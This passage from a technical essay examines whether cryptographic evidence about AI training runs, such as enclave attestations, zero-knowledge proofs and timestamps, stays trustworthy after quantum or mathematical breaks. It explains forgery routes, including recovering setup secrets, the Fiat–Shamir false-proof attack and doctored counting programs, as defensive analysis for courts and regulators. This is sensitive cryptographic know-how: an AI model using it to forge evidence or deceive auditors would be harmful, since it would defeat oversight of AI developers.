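Bulletproofs, a proof system used by the cryptocurrency Monero, needs no trusted setup. Its public parameters are a list of curve points [g₁], [g₂] and so on, which the designers derive from hashes of a public text. To commit to the numbers a₁, a₂ and so on, the prover publishes the point

[a₁ · g₁ + a₂ · g₂ + …].

The hashing shows that nobody chose these points while knowing the numbers behind them. But those numbers still exist, and a quantum computer can find how they relate to one another. A prover who knows these relations can commit to one set of values and later answer the verifier's questions as if it had committed to another, as a developer that knows h can with a Pedersen commitment. The proof system then no longer rules out false statements.

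The 2037 expert could repeat the hashing and confirm that the developer generated the parameters honestly, but this wouldn't show whether the proof is genuine. This weakness affects zkDL, zkLLMPoT and the version of ZkAudit without a setup secret, since all three rely on the discrete logarithm problem. In each, a forger could use the result of one calculation on the shared points to make any number of forgeries. If developers derived new points for every proof, a forger would only have to run the quantum computer again for each one.

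These systems removed the danger that someone kept a secret from the start. A Bulletproofs proof that provably existed in 2027 remains good evidence if nobody could solve the discrete logarithm problem until 2034. The same is true of a KZG proof if at least one participant in the setup ceremony destroyed their factor.

### Signing keys fall one at a time, except near the root

Each enclave has its own attestation key, so solving one discrete logarithm exposes only one machine. A developer that owns its servers would gain little from solving one, because it can already extract the key with a physical attack such as TEE.fail.

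Attestations from rented servers would lose more of their value as evidence than those from the developer's own servers. They were better evidence because the developer couldn't reach the hardware in a guarded data centre. With a quantum computer, the developer could forge them without access to the hardware, using only the public key in the certificate it already has on file.

Breaking the keys of all 1,250 servers in the earlier example would take about 16 days on the superconducting design, at 18 minutes per key, and 34 years on Oratomic's 26,000-qubit design, at ten days per key. A forger with the slower machine would attack a key higher in the chain instead. Breaking Intel's root key would take only one calculation, and the key's public half has been available since 2018.

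| What the quantum computer recovers | What the forger can then produce |
|---|---|
| One machine's attestation key | Attestations from that machine |
| Intel's root key | Attestations from any machine, including ones that never existed |
| τ from a KZG ceremony | False proofs about any program that uses those parameters |
| δ from a Groth16 setup | False proofs about one program |
| The relation between two points in a setup-free system | False proofs in every system that uses those points |

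Intel could limit the damage to old records by preserving a list of the certificates it issued. The court's expert could then reject an attestation from a machine that never existed, and the forger would have to attack the keys of real machines one by one. A proof system has no comparable list, because developers make proofs without telling the organisers of the ceremony.

A record's value would again depend on q, the chance that a developer with a false claim would have forged it. If only a few organisations have a quantum computer in 2036, an ordinary developer could probably show that it had no access to one. Google would find that harder, since it builds quantum computers and also trains large AI models. If the agreement is between states, those states are among the most likely first owners of a quantum computer.

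### The December 2026 disclosures

New mathematics could also make the discrete logarithm problem easier on ordinary computers. This became a practical concern in the first days of December 2026, though much about it is still secret.

On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged the operators of national security systems, such as military and classified networks, to move to post-quantum cryptography at once. NSA (2026) explained that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. In a joint statement the same day, NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director judged the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography.

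Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. According to the companies, the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, and are unrelated to the lattice results that Anthropic had published days earlier. NIST (2026) had also said that it remained confident in those standards after assessing the published results.

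None of these statements names an affected algorithm. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, concluded from the NSA's advice that 256-bit curves, including P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought (*What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, 2026). According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken.

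Valsorda's inference relies partly on a list of algorithms that operators should look for. The list, as Garrett (2026) quotes it in *What do we do with keys?*, includes pairing-based cryptography and elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, so it covers Intel's attestations and proofs built on KZG or Groth16. But Garrett notes that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each type, so an algorithm's absence from its recommendations doesn't imply a weakness. Matishak and Martin (2026) also point out in *Feds* that the guidance doesn't describe the listed algorithms as broken.

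On 3 December, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported other experts' view that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. The companies have since confirmed that the weaknesses are real, but that doesn't mean anyone can use them to forge a signature. Soghoian reports that Schneier himself noted that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They would call a 256-bit curve broken if a new attack took 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹²⁸, but the cluster of 10,000 graphics processors would still need about four billion years to carry out that attack. If the attack took 2⁶⁴ steps, the cluster would need three weeks.

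A court would find it harder to date a mathematical break than a quantum one. A quantum computer with half a million qubits is a large engineering project, so people would probably hear about it while it was being built. A mathematical method can fit in a short document, and a person or an agency may have known it for years. Soghoian raises the possibility that the NSA already knew of the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. This is sensible for security, but it means a later court won't know when even the known discoveries were made.

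Another problem for the 2027 developer is that its files will date from after these discoveries. If the weaknesses turn out to allow practical forgeries on P-256, someone could have forged an Intel attestation on the day the run ended, so proof that the file existed in 2027 wouldn't show that it was genuine. While few people know the method, an ordinary developer could still argue that it had no way to use it. Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't make that argument as easily about their own training runs. They have restricted access to the findings, and records of who had access could become important evidence.

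### The deadlines for moving to new signatures

The United States had already shortened its migration timetable in June 2026. According to Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026), the executive order requires post-quantum key establishment, in which two computers agree on an encryption key, a year before post-quantum signatures. Both deadlines apply to the government's most important systems, and Vought gives agencies until 2035 for the rest. Wiley Connect's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography* summarises the separate rules for national security systems.

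| Who has to move | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Google | Its own major systems | 2029 |
| US agencies, most important systems | Key establishment | 31 December 2030 |
| US agencies, most important systems | Signatures | 31 December 2031 |
| US agencies, remaining systems | Everything | 2035 |
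| US national security systems | Everything | 2035 |

The companies set their own dates, and the government's may change. Soghoian reports that NIST plans to publish a faster schedule for retiring the older algorithms. Certified products are also scarce. Only 16 post-quantum implementations had the certification that federal buyers need by September 2026, according to the R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026).

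The government's plan puts key establishment before signatures because attackers can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. A website's signature only has to be secure until the visitor's browser checks it, so a forgery in 2035 can't affect a visit in 2027. A training record's signature must still be reliable when an expert checks it in 2037. A developer could follow the federal timetable and still sign records with elliptic curves until the end of 2031, although some of those records may have to last for decades. Valsorda also thinks that post-quantum signatures have become urgent since the disclosures.

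### Enclaves with post-quantum signatures

In 2025, Intel, AMD, Nvidia and Amazon all signed their standard enclave attestations with elliptic curves alone. Intel's and AMD's report formats each have a field that identifies the signature algorithm, so the vendors can add a new one without designing the format from scratch. Vought lists device attestation among the things federal agencies must move to post-quantum algorithms, which gives the vendors a commercial reason to support them.

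A vendor would have to replace every signature in the chain. Suppose Intel gave the attestation key a post-quantum algorithm but still certified it with a P-256 key. A forger could derive the P-256 private key and use it to certify a new post-quantum attestation key of their own. The expert would see a modern signature on the report and might overlook the P-256 signature on the attestation key's certificate.

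During the transition, a vendor can put two signatures on the same report, one with ECDSA and one with ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard. The verifier accepts the report only if both are valid, so a forger has to break both schemes. Vought describes this "hybrid" approach as a useful but complicated stopgap. It also means that an unexpected weakness in the newer scheme wouldn't immediately make a training record forgeable, though it doesn't help if someone steals both signing keys from the same chip.

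Older chips may be difficult to convert. NSA warns that buyers may find it difficult or impossible to update hardware roots of trust, the built-in keys and checks that a device's security depends on. On Intel chips, software could derive new kinds of keys from the random secret stored in the chip's fuses, but the processor recognises Intel's own enclaves by an RSA signature. A machine's owner with a quantum computer could forge that signature, load a fake Intel enclave and have it reveal the new keys.

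New hardware can avoid this. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra, an open design for a chip's root of trust, and its second version supports the post-quantum signature scheme ML-DSA alongside elliptic curves. A developer buying servers for a 2027 run should ask the vendor whether the enclave's attestation and every certificate above it have post-quantum signatures, because a chip can support ML-DSA at start-up and still sign its attestations with an elliptic curve.

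## Do hash-based and lattice-based proofs last longer?

Shor's algorithm breaks elliptic curves and RSA, but some proof systems use neither. Hash-based proofs rely mainly on a hash function, and lattice-based proofs rely on problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Both kinds can work without a trusted setup. A developer that used either kind in 2027 would be much less vulnerable to the quantum computers described above, but researchers have found other weaknesses in both since 2025.

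### From a training run to a hash tree

The best-known hash-based proof is the STARK. Ray and El Jazmi used it for back-propagation, which calculates how each weight should change. The prover first writes out a trace, a table with one row for each step of the computation. Fixed rules link neighbouring rows. One such rule is that a new weight equals the old weight minus the learning rate times the gradient.

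The prover then treats each column as values of a polynomial and calculates that polynomial's value at more points. If a column holds four numbers, exactly one polynomial of degree 3 or less passes through them, and the prover might calculate its value at 16 points. These 16 values are a codeword of a Reed–Solomon code, and the fraction 4/16 is the code's rate. Two different polynomials of degree 3 or less agree at three points at most, so changing one number in the column changes at least 13 of the 16 values. A verifier who checks a few values at random will probably notice the change.

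To commit to the list, the prover hashes every value, then repeatedly hashes the digests in pairs until only one is left. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last digest is its root. The prover can later reveal one value together with the neighbouring digests along its path to the root. For a list of 16 million values, that takes 24 digests.

A certain division leaves no remainder, as in the KZG scheme, and produces another low-degree polynomial if and only if the trace follows every rule. The verifier therefore only needs to check whether a committed list comes from a low-degree polynomial, or is close to a list that does.

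The usual test, called FRI, shortens the list by folding it. Take the polynomial 3 + 5X + 2X² + 4X³, with arithmetic modulo 101 as before. The prover separates the even and odd powers and writes Y for X²:

(3 + 2Y) + X · (5 + 4Y).

The verifier picks a random number, say 10, and the prover substitutes it for the single X. This gives 53 + 42Y, which has a third of the degree and needs a list half as long. With a second random number, 2, the prover gets 53 + 2 × 42 = 137, which is 36 modulo 101. This leaves only a constant, which the verifier can read directly.

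The verifier also checks that the prover folded correctly. The first polynomial is 14 at X = 1 and −4 at X = −1. Half their sum is 5 and half their difference is 9, so the folded value should be 5 + 10 × 9 = 95. The second polynomial at Y = 1 is 53 + 42, which is also 95. Each such check at a random point is called a query.

### How long a hash function lasts

A prover who can find two inputs with the same digest can open one root to two different values and choose between them after seeing the queries. With 256-bit digests, an ordinary computer needs about 2¹²⁸ attempts to find such a collision. The best quantum method needs about 2⁸⁵ steps in theory, but also a quantum memory of about that size.

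Some older hash functions did not last as long as a medical developer would need. Researchers found collisions in MD5 in 2004, 12 years after its publication, and in SHA-1 in 2017, after 22 years. Cryptographers had published partial attacks on both years earlier. SHA-256 dates from 2001, and nobody has published a practical attack on the full function. The medical assistant's training records may have to last until 2062, when SHA-256 will be 61 years old.

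Many proof systems use newer hash functions such as Poseidon, which reduce the computation needed for one proof to verify another but have received less scrutiny. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) mentions attacks on Poseidon and SHA-1 that each improve on earlier ones by less than a factor of ten. These attacks aren't strong enough to forge anything, but a developer that needs its proof to last for decades has a reason to prefer an older function, even though it requires more computation.

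### How many queries are enough?

Suppose a cheating prover's list differs from every codeword in at least a fraction δ of its places. Each query then catches the prover with a probability of about δ, so the chance that s queries all miss is

(1 − δ)ˢ.

If this chance is 2⁻¹²⁸, cryptographers say the proof has 128 bits of security. The calculation depends on how large δ can be while the test still works. *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes* (Goyal and Guruswami, 2025) gives 1 − √ρ, the "Johnson radius", as a value that works, where ρ is the rate. Many projects instead relied on a conjecture that δ could be almost 1 − ρ. The chance that one query misses is √ρ under the proved bound and about ρ under the conjecture.

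At a rate of 1/4, each query adds one bit of security under the proved bound and two under the conjecture. The table shows the results for three rates, leaving out other sources of error.

| Rate | Length of list compared with trace | Queries | Proved bits | Bits under the old conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 times | 128 | 64 | 128 |
| 1/4 | 4 times | 64 | 64 | 128 |
| 1/4 | 4 times | 128 | 128 | 256 |
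| 1/16 | 16 times | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| 1/16 | 16 times | 64 | 128 | 256 |

A proof with 64 proved bits may still be hard to forge, because there may be no known attack that takes only 2⁶⁴ attempts. But such an attack hasn't been ruled out, and the cluster of 10,000 graphics processors from the earlier example could make that many attempts in three weeks.

With 128 proved bits of security, a quantum computer could reduce a forger's search to about 2⁶⁴ hash calculations, most of which it would have to do one after another. Even if each calculation took only 15 microseconds, the time for a single gate in the design by Babbush and colleagues, the search would take more than six million years. Using a hundred such machines would make the search only ten times faster.

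Provers usually test many columns at once by adding them together with random multipliers, which can also reduce security for long training runs. *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* (2026) gives the error of this step in the classical analysis as n/q, where n is the length of the list and q is the number of values in the number system. With q = 2¹²⁸ and a list of 2³⁰ values, about a billion, the error is 2⁻⁹⁸, so the proof has at most 98 proved bits of security, however many queries the verifier makes. The paper proposes a different way of combining the columns that reduces the error to about 1/q, which would recover nearly all of the lost 30 bits.

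### The conjectures that fell in 2025

In November 2025, three papers released within about a week showed that the old conjecture was false for some parameters. *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) refuted several versions, including ones that FRI and its newer relatives STIR and WHIR relied on. The Ethereum Foundation had announced a prize for settling the question shortly before the results appeared, according to Veridise's *Proximity Gap and Correlated Agreement*.

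The papers didn't break every proof that relied on the conjecture. *Proximity Gaps* (Mohnblatt, 2025) describes three ranges of δ: small values are proved secure, the largest are now known to be unsafe, and the security of a wide range in between is unknown. A project can move just outside the unsafe range, which makes its proofs up to 2–3% larger. Moving all the way to proved security hardly changes the prover's work, but it roughly doubles the size of the proof and the time needed to check it. This matches the table, where 64 queries at a rate of 1/4 become 128.

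Kadianakis (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, wrote for the Ethereum Foundation that systems advertised with 100 bits of security might have only 80, which would reduce the computation needed for a forgery by a factor of about a million. The foundation asked teams that build proofs for Ethereum to reach 100 bits of proven security by the end of May 2026 and 128 by the end of the year. It also capped proof sizes at 600 KiB, and then at 300 KiB. Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis (2026), in *zkEVM Security Sprint*, set requirements for the papers in which teams must describe their designs. The last milestone includes a security proof for the whole architecture.

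The change was still under way in August 2026. The Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) says that deployed systems aim for 128 bits of security, but that this level is fully guaranteed only if the remaining conjectures hold. It invites people to use AI agents to improve a proved bound, and the proof checker Lean verifies every submission.

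The doubling is worthwhile for a training record because the 2027 developer only has to store its proof, whereas a blockchain has to send each proof to thousands of computers within seconds. In 2037, the court's expert can read the rate and the number of queries from the proof system's settings and recalculate the proof's security. A theorem proved by 2027 will still hold then, unless it contains an error, but a conjecture could be disproved in the meantime. New theorems could also show that the old proof is stronger than anyone could establish in 2027.

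### The hash that replaces a live verifier

In the folding example, a verifier picked the numbers 10 and 2 at random. A proof in an archive has no live verifier, so the prover uses the Fiat–Shamir method, computing these numbers from a hash of its earlier commitments. Security proofs for this method usually assume an ideal hash function whose outputs are completely random, whereas real hash functions are short, public programs.

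In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov used that difference to prove false statements in a system based on GKR, a widely studied way to check a computation layer by layer. They built a program that calculates the Fiat–Shamir hash. The program can therefore work out in advance the point at which the verifier will check it, and produce wrong values that pass the check. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains the attack in *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) and warns that ideal models can make people trust schemes that are insecure in practice.

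The attack works with any hash function, so a stronger one would not stop it. The three researchers also showed that they could alter any ordinary program so that it still always gives the same output but allows a false proof. Running the altered program on test data would not reveal the change.

Bruce Schneier called the paper exciting in theory but did not expect it to lead to practical attacks. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, he noted that researchers have published many contrived failures of Fiat-Shamir since 1986, and that natural cases are completely different.

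That reply is weaker for training evidence than for most uses, because the developer writes the training program and has a motive to contrive it. Kaizen, which proves every iteration of training, also uses a GKR-style method. The court's expert should look for a hash calculation in the program with no good reason to be there. A regulator could also require the developer to deposit its program first, then supply a random string that the Fiat–Shamir hash must include. This blocks the simplest version of the attack, though the researchers also describe less practical versions that work even if the attacker doesn't know the hash beforehand.

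Nobody has shown such an attack on a STARK for an ordinary program. But STARKs also use Fiat–Shamir, and their usual security proofs rely on the same assumption about the hash.

### False proofs from faulty programs

In April 2026, the security company Trail of Bits produced a false proof without attacking any cryptography. It targeted the zero-knowledge proof that Babbush and colleagues had published about their secret quantum circuit. They had generated that proof by running a checking program inside a zkVM, a virtual machine that can prove it ran an ordinary program correctly. The program simulated the circuit and counted its qubits and gates.

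Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* describes two mistakes in the program. To save time, its programmers had switched off a check on the numbers that identify each type of operation. An invalid number made the program skip the instruction that counted a Toffoli gate and jump to the one that carried it out. The program also let an operation use the same qubit as both inputs and the output, which a real quantum circuit can't do. This reset the qubit to zero.

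| | Google's low-gate circuit | Google's low-qubit circuit | Trail of Bits' false proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 17 million | 17 million | 8.3 million |
| Qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates reported | 2.1 million | 2.7 million | 0 |

The circuit behind the false proof actually used almost six million Toffoli gates. Google's verification software accepted the proof, which had the same verification key as the genuine ones. Google has since corrected the program, and the false proof doesn't affect Google's scientific claims.

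The 2027 developer's compute claim could fail in much the same way. If the training program counts its arithmetic operations, a dishonest developer might find an input that makes it perform some without counting them. The proof would still correctly show that the program ran and printed a number below 10²⁶. A hash-based proof gives no protection here, because the flaw is in the program.

Code that the developer didn't write can also contain mistakes. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, July 2026) reported that an AI auditor had found one in a library for the zkVM OpenVM. The library didn't fully check a value supplied by the prover, so a dishonest prover could make it confirm any equation between elliptic-curve pairings. The proving system itself was sound, and OpenVM fixed the library.

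By 2037, such auditors will probably find flaws in 2027 software that its authors missed. As with a mistake in a trusted setup, the court would have to judge whether the developer knew about the flaw in 2027. The expert can look for signs of intent in the program.

Developers can reduce the risk by writing a formal proof that the software does what its specification requires. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* gives one reason to do this: the company's method for adding zero knowledge to hash-based proofs depends on about 30 pages of delicate arguments that nobody had peer-reviewed. Even with a formal proof, people still have to check that the formal statement matches the real program.

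### The price of hash-based proofs

FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, is a current hash-based system for large models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a provider uses it to commit to a model and prove that a particular reply came from that model. FlashProve does not prove anything about how the provider trained the model. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that it uses hash functions to turn an interactive proof into one that people can store, and that Anthropic describes it as post-quantum.

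The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives these figures:

- A proof for 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, takes up 18.78 MB.
- Checking it takes about 17 seconds on ordinary processors.
- Proving takes about 72 times as much graphics-processor time as running the model, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested.
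- Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, once per model.

FlashProve's proofs are 18.78 MB, almost 150,000 times the size of a 128-byte Groth16 proof. An archive can easily store a file that size, but the cost of making the proof is a bigger obstacle. If someone built a system that proved training at the same relative cost, proving a $50 million run would cost about $3.6 billion. Training also changes the weights at every step. Committing to the new weights after each of 100,000 steps, at 39 minutes each time, would take one machine more than seven years, although many machines could share the work.

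A general zkVM would cost far more. Rothblum, who worked on the Fiat–Shamir attack, estimates its overhead at 10,000 to 1,000,000 times. At 10,000 times, proving a $50 million training run would cost $500 billion.

Many projects wrap a hash-based proof in a Groth16 proof to get a small file, as Babbush and colleagues did. The wrapper has all the weaknesses of Groth16, so a developer that wants its evidence to last should keep the original hash-based proof, even if the regulator asks only for the Groth16 proof.

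FlashProve also comes with a fast verifier and a slow one. The slow one has a formal proof in Lean that it accepts only statements covered by the security theorem. The two verifiers agreed on every test. Pogorelec adds that the published paper, the Lean version and the working code might still differ, and that the team doesn't promise they match.

### What happened to lattices in 2026

Lattice-based proofs can be more compact than hash-based ones. A simple version of their commitment multiplies small secret numbers by large public ones, adds the results, and takes the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. If the public numbers are 17 and 43, the secret numbers are 2 and 3, and the fixed number is 101, the sum is 17 × 2 + 43 × 3 = 163 and the commitment is 62.

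Other pairs, such as 0 and 86, also give 62, but both secret numbers must lie between −3 and 3, and in this example only the pair 2 and 3 qualifies. Real schemes use hundreds or thousands of numbers, and other small solutions usually exist. The commitment stays binding as long as nobody can find them.

Most practical schemes save space and time by using structured lattices, in which a fixed algebraic rule generates a large table from a much shorter list of numbers. Attackers may be able to exploit that rule. Unstructured lattices are less efficient but give attackers less to exploit.

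In July 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. AI agents, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not a lattice specialist, found the attack in about 60 hours for about $100,000. The attack uses a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited before. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, it cut the expected work to recover a signing key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long for the same security. According to Anthropic, the attack does not apply to other lattice schemes.

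A more general result came in November 2026, when Anthropic found a quantum algorithm for problems on module lattices. These structured lattices underlie NIST's main post-quantum standards, including the signature scheme ML-DSA. For a fixed number of components, the algorithm's running time grows roughly like n^(log n), where n is the size of each component.

Larger keys add much less security against an attack that needs n^(log₂ n) steps than against an older attack that needs, say, 2^(n/8) steps. Doubling n from 1,024 to 2,048 raises the number of steps from 2¹²⁸ to 2²⁵⁶ for the older attack, but only from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2¹²¹ for the other.

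These numbers only illustrate the growth, because the real algorithm needs enormous additional resources. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG)'s *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest NIST versions. The best earlier attacks need vastly fewer resources and are still impractical. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, adds that the standards use components of size 256, 512 or 1,024, while the attack gains its advantage only at extremely large sizes. Ryan recommends that users do nothing for now, but says that cryptographers should reassess the strength of the keys.

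CIRG expects improvements to the algorithm soon, and nobody knows whether they will reduce the computation needed to attack real systems. This uncertainty is a serious problem for evidence, because a developer can't change the scheme behind a proof it filed in 2027. Proof systems also use their own lattice sizes, so CIRG's estimate for the NIST standards doesn't automatically apply to them.

Unstructured lattices fared better. Anthropic found no faster attack on the mainstream systems that use them, and some of its other results strengthened their theoretical basis. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence in their favour. It also asks AI companies to publish which systems resisted their attacks and how much effort they spent on each, which would help a developer choose a proof system that must last 35 years.

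### Requiring both proofs or accepting either

One way to prepare for surprises is to use proofs that depend on different mathematics. CIRG encourages combining schemes with different foundations. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses they disclosed in December 2026 don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards because those standards depend on different mathematics.

The company LayerZero is building a hash-based prover for its blockchain alongside an existing lattice-based one. Chowdhary (2026), in *LayerZero Adds Hash-Based Proving to Jolt Pro*, reports that the company expects the hash-based prover to be at least as fast and the lattice-based one to produce smaller proofs. LayerZero says a flaw in one would not automatically compromise the other, but its developers choose one prover for each application, so each proof still depends on just one of them.

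A court or regulator could ask for both a hash-based and a lattice-based proof. Suppose each kind has a 10% chance of becoming forgeable by 2037, and the two risks are independent. If the rules require both proofs to pass, the chance that a forger could succeed is 1%, because both kinds would have to be forgeable. If the rules accept either proof, the chance is 19%, which is worse than the 10% for a single kind of proof.

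The two risks are not fully independent, because both proofs may rely on the same hash function for the Fiat–Shamir step or on the same faulty training program. A 2% chance of such a shared failure would raise the risk that both proofs fail from 1% to about 3%. Using different hash functions and separately written programs would reduce this risk.

Each proof must also cover the whole claim. If the hash-based proof shows that the dataset excluded the publisher's archive and the lattice-based proof shows that this dataset produced the model, someone who can forge either proof can deceive the court.

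Few developers could afford two complete proofs of training, since producing both would cost about as much as producing each separately. An attestation costs very little by comparison. The 2027 developer's attestation and proof could both become forgeable after a single advance against elliptic curves. If the developer replaced its proof with a hash-based one and the court required both files, a forger would need an attestation key as well as a way to fake the hash-based proof.

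## Can timestamps or evolving keys save evidence made before a break?

Nobody outside the company recorded the date of the 2027 developer's files, so a later key leak or quantum computer can make them untrustworthy as evidence even if they are genuine. An independent timestamp can prevent this. If nobody could forge such a file before 2034, a file shown to have existed in 2027 isn't a forgery.

Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) argued in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* that a digital signature timestamped before its key leaked remains trustworthy, because only the legitimate signer could have made it at that time. To use this argument in 2037, the developer has to show that the file dates from 2027 and that it had no way to forge the file then.

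### Ways to fix a date

Bayer and colleagues explain how to date a file through cause and effect. A file that contains something unpredictable, such as a day's closing share prices, can't be older than that day. To show that a file existed by a certain day, its owner has to use it to cause an event that others can observe. Publishing the file's digest is enough and doesn't reveal the contents. In practice, nobody can choose a digest first and find a matching file later, so the file must be older than the publication.

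The two methods also work together. If the training program puts a random number published on the morning of 1 April 2027 into its attestation, and the developer publishes the attestation's digest that evening, the attestation must date from that day.

Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta had proposed a timestamping service in 1991 that links digests into a chain. In simplified form, if dₙ is the digest of the nth file and H is a hash function, the service calculates

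Lₙ = H(Lₙ₋₁, dₙ, time).

To insert a backdated file after number 500, the service would have to change L₅₀₁ and every later link, including links that other customers already hold, so customers don't have to trust the service. A second proposal had randomly chosen customers sign each digest. The digest determined who was chosen, so a dishonest customer couldn't pick friends to sign.

Bayer and colleagues replaced the long chain with a hash tree like the one in a STARK. A service can combine a million digests into one root and publish only the root. Each customer keeps the 20 digests on the path from their file to the root. Bayer and colleagues suggested printing the root in a newspaper, because libraries in many places keep newspapers on microfilm. According to *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used these ideas since 1995 and prints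 its current digest in the New York Times.

Most commercial services use a simpler method, which became an internet standard in 2001. The customer sends a digest, and a timestamping authority adds the time and signs both. Qualified timestamps, whose dates European courts presume to be accurate, usually work this way. But anyone who steals the authority's key can backdate timestamps. Many authorities still sign with RSA or elliptic curves, so a quantum computer that can forge the 2027 attestation can also forge their timestamp on it.

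Public ledgers avoid this weakness. Bitcoin's blocks form a chain of hashes, and anyone can pay to put a digest in a block, which is dated to within a few hours. Someone with a quantum computer could steal coins by forging signatures, but to change a block from 2027 they would have to redo the enormous computation behind every later block and get people to discard their existing copies.

Transparency logs require fewer resources. The best-known ones record website certificates in a growing hash tree, and the operator regularly signs the new root. Outsiders can check that each new tree contains the old one. A dishonest operator could still show different trees to different people, so independent witnesses should keep copies of the roots.

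| Method | Who can backdate a file | After elliptic curves are broken |
|---|---|---|
| Signed timestamp | The authority, or anyone with its key | Anyone who can use the break, if the authority signs with elliptic curves |
| Digest in a newspaper | Nobody, as long as copies survive | No change |
| Bitcoin | Someone able to redo all later blocks | No change |
| Transparency log | The operator, if nobody else keeps the roots | No change for roots that others kept |

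Haber and Stornetta note in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* that linked timestamps depend on certain hash values staying available. Operators of transparency logs often close them after a few years. The developer should therefore store its own path of digests and publish the root somewhere that will still exist in 2037.

### Renewing a timestamp and renewing a hash

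A timestamp can itself become forgeable, so its owner has to renew it before its cryptography fails. Bayer and colleagues' method is to timestamp the file and its old timestamp together, using stronger cryptography. The new timestamp shows that the old one existed when nobody could forge it, so the old date can still be trusted.

Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch (2007) turned this into an internet standard, *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, with two procedures. One is for when only the signature on the old timestamp is at risk. The archive hashes the old timestamp and gets a new timestamp for that hash. This doesn't require the original file, and a hash tree lets the archive renew millions of timestamps at once.

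If the hash function is at risk, the archive has to read the original files again. For a file F with earlier timestamps T and a new hash function H′, it calculates

H′(H′(F) + H′(T)),

where + joins two strings, and gets a timestamp for the result. Bouncy Castle's *Class ERSEvidenceRecord* documents free software that carries out both procedures.

Haber and Stornetta's 1991 method for renewing timestamps was flawed because it renewed the old timestamp without the file. An old timestamp identifies its file only by a digest, and renewing the timestamp doesn't make that digest any stronger. If someone later finds another file with the same digest, the renewed timestamp is valid for both files.

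### The 2027 files with a dated chain

Suppose the developer handles its files as follows, and the cryptography then fails in two stages.

1. On 1 April 2027 the developer puts the attestation, the proof, the run record and the training program into one archive file. An authority timestamps the file's SHA-256 digest with an elliptic-curve signature.
2. In 2030 the developer reads the archive file again, hashes it with a function from a different family, and has the new digest and the old timestamp timestamped together with a post-quantum signature.
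3. In 2032 somebody breaks elliptic curves. Anyone can now forge both the attestation and the first timestamp.
4. In 2034 researchers publish a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 digest as an existing one.
5. In 2037 the publisher sues.

The court's expert works backwards from the 2030 timestamp. Its cryptography is still sound in 2037, so the archive file and the first timestamp existed in 2030. Elliptic curves and SHA-256 were both still secure in 2030, so the first timestamp is genuine and the file existed on 1 April 2027. Nobody could have used the 2032 break by that date, so it doesn't cast doubt on the attestation.

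Everything depends on what the developer did in 2030.

| Action in 2030 | After the signature break of 2032 | After the hash break of 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| None | The 2027 date is worthless | The 2027 date is worthless |
| Renewed only the old timestamp | The date holds | The developer can swap the file |
| Renewed the timestamp and read the file again | The date holds | The date holds |

The second row shows the 1991 mistake, which is easy to overlook because the verification software still reports a valid chain. In 2035 the developer could write a run record that omits the publisher's archive, sign a matching attestation with a forged key, and adjust meaningless bytes until the new archive file has the old digest. A developer that renewed only the timestamp in 2030 could still repair the chain by reading the file again before 2034. After that, a renewal would show only that one of the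 files matching the old digest existed on the later date.

A late renewal also can't fix the problem in the first row. If the developer first renews in 2033, the new timestamp shows only that the file existed in 2033, one year after forgery became possible.

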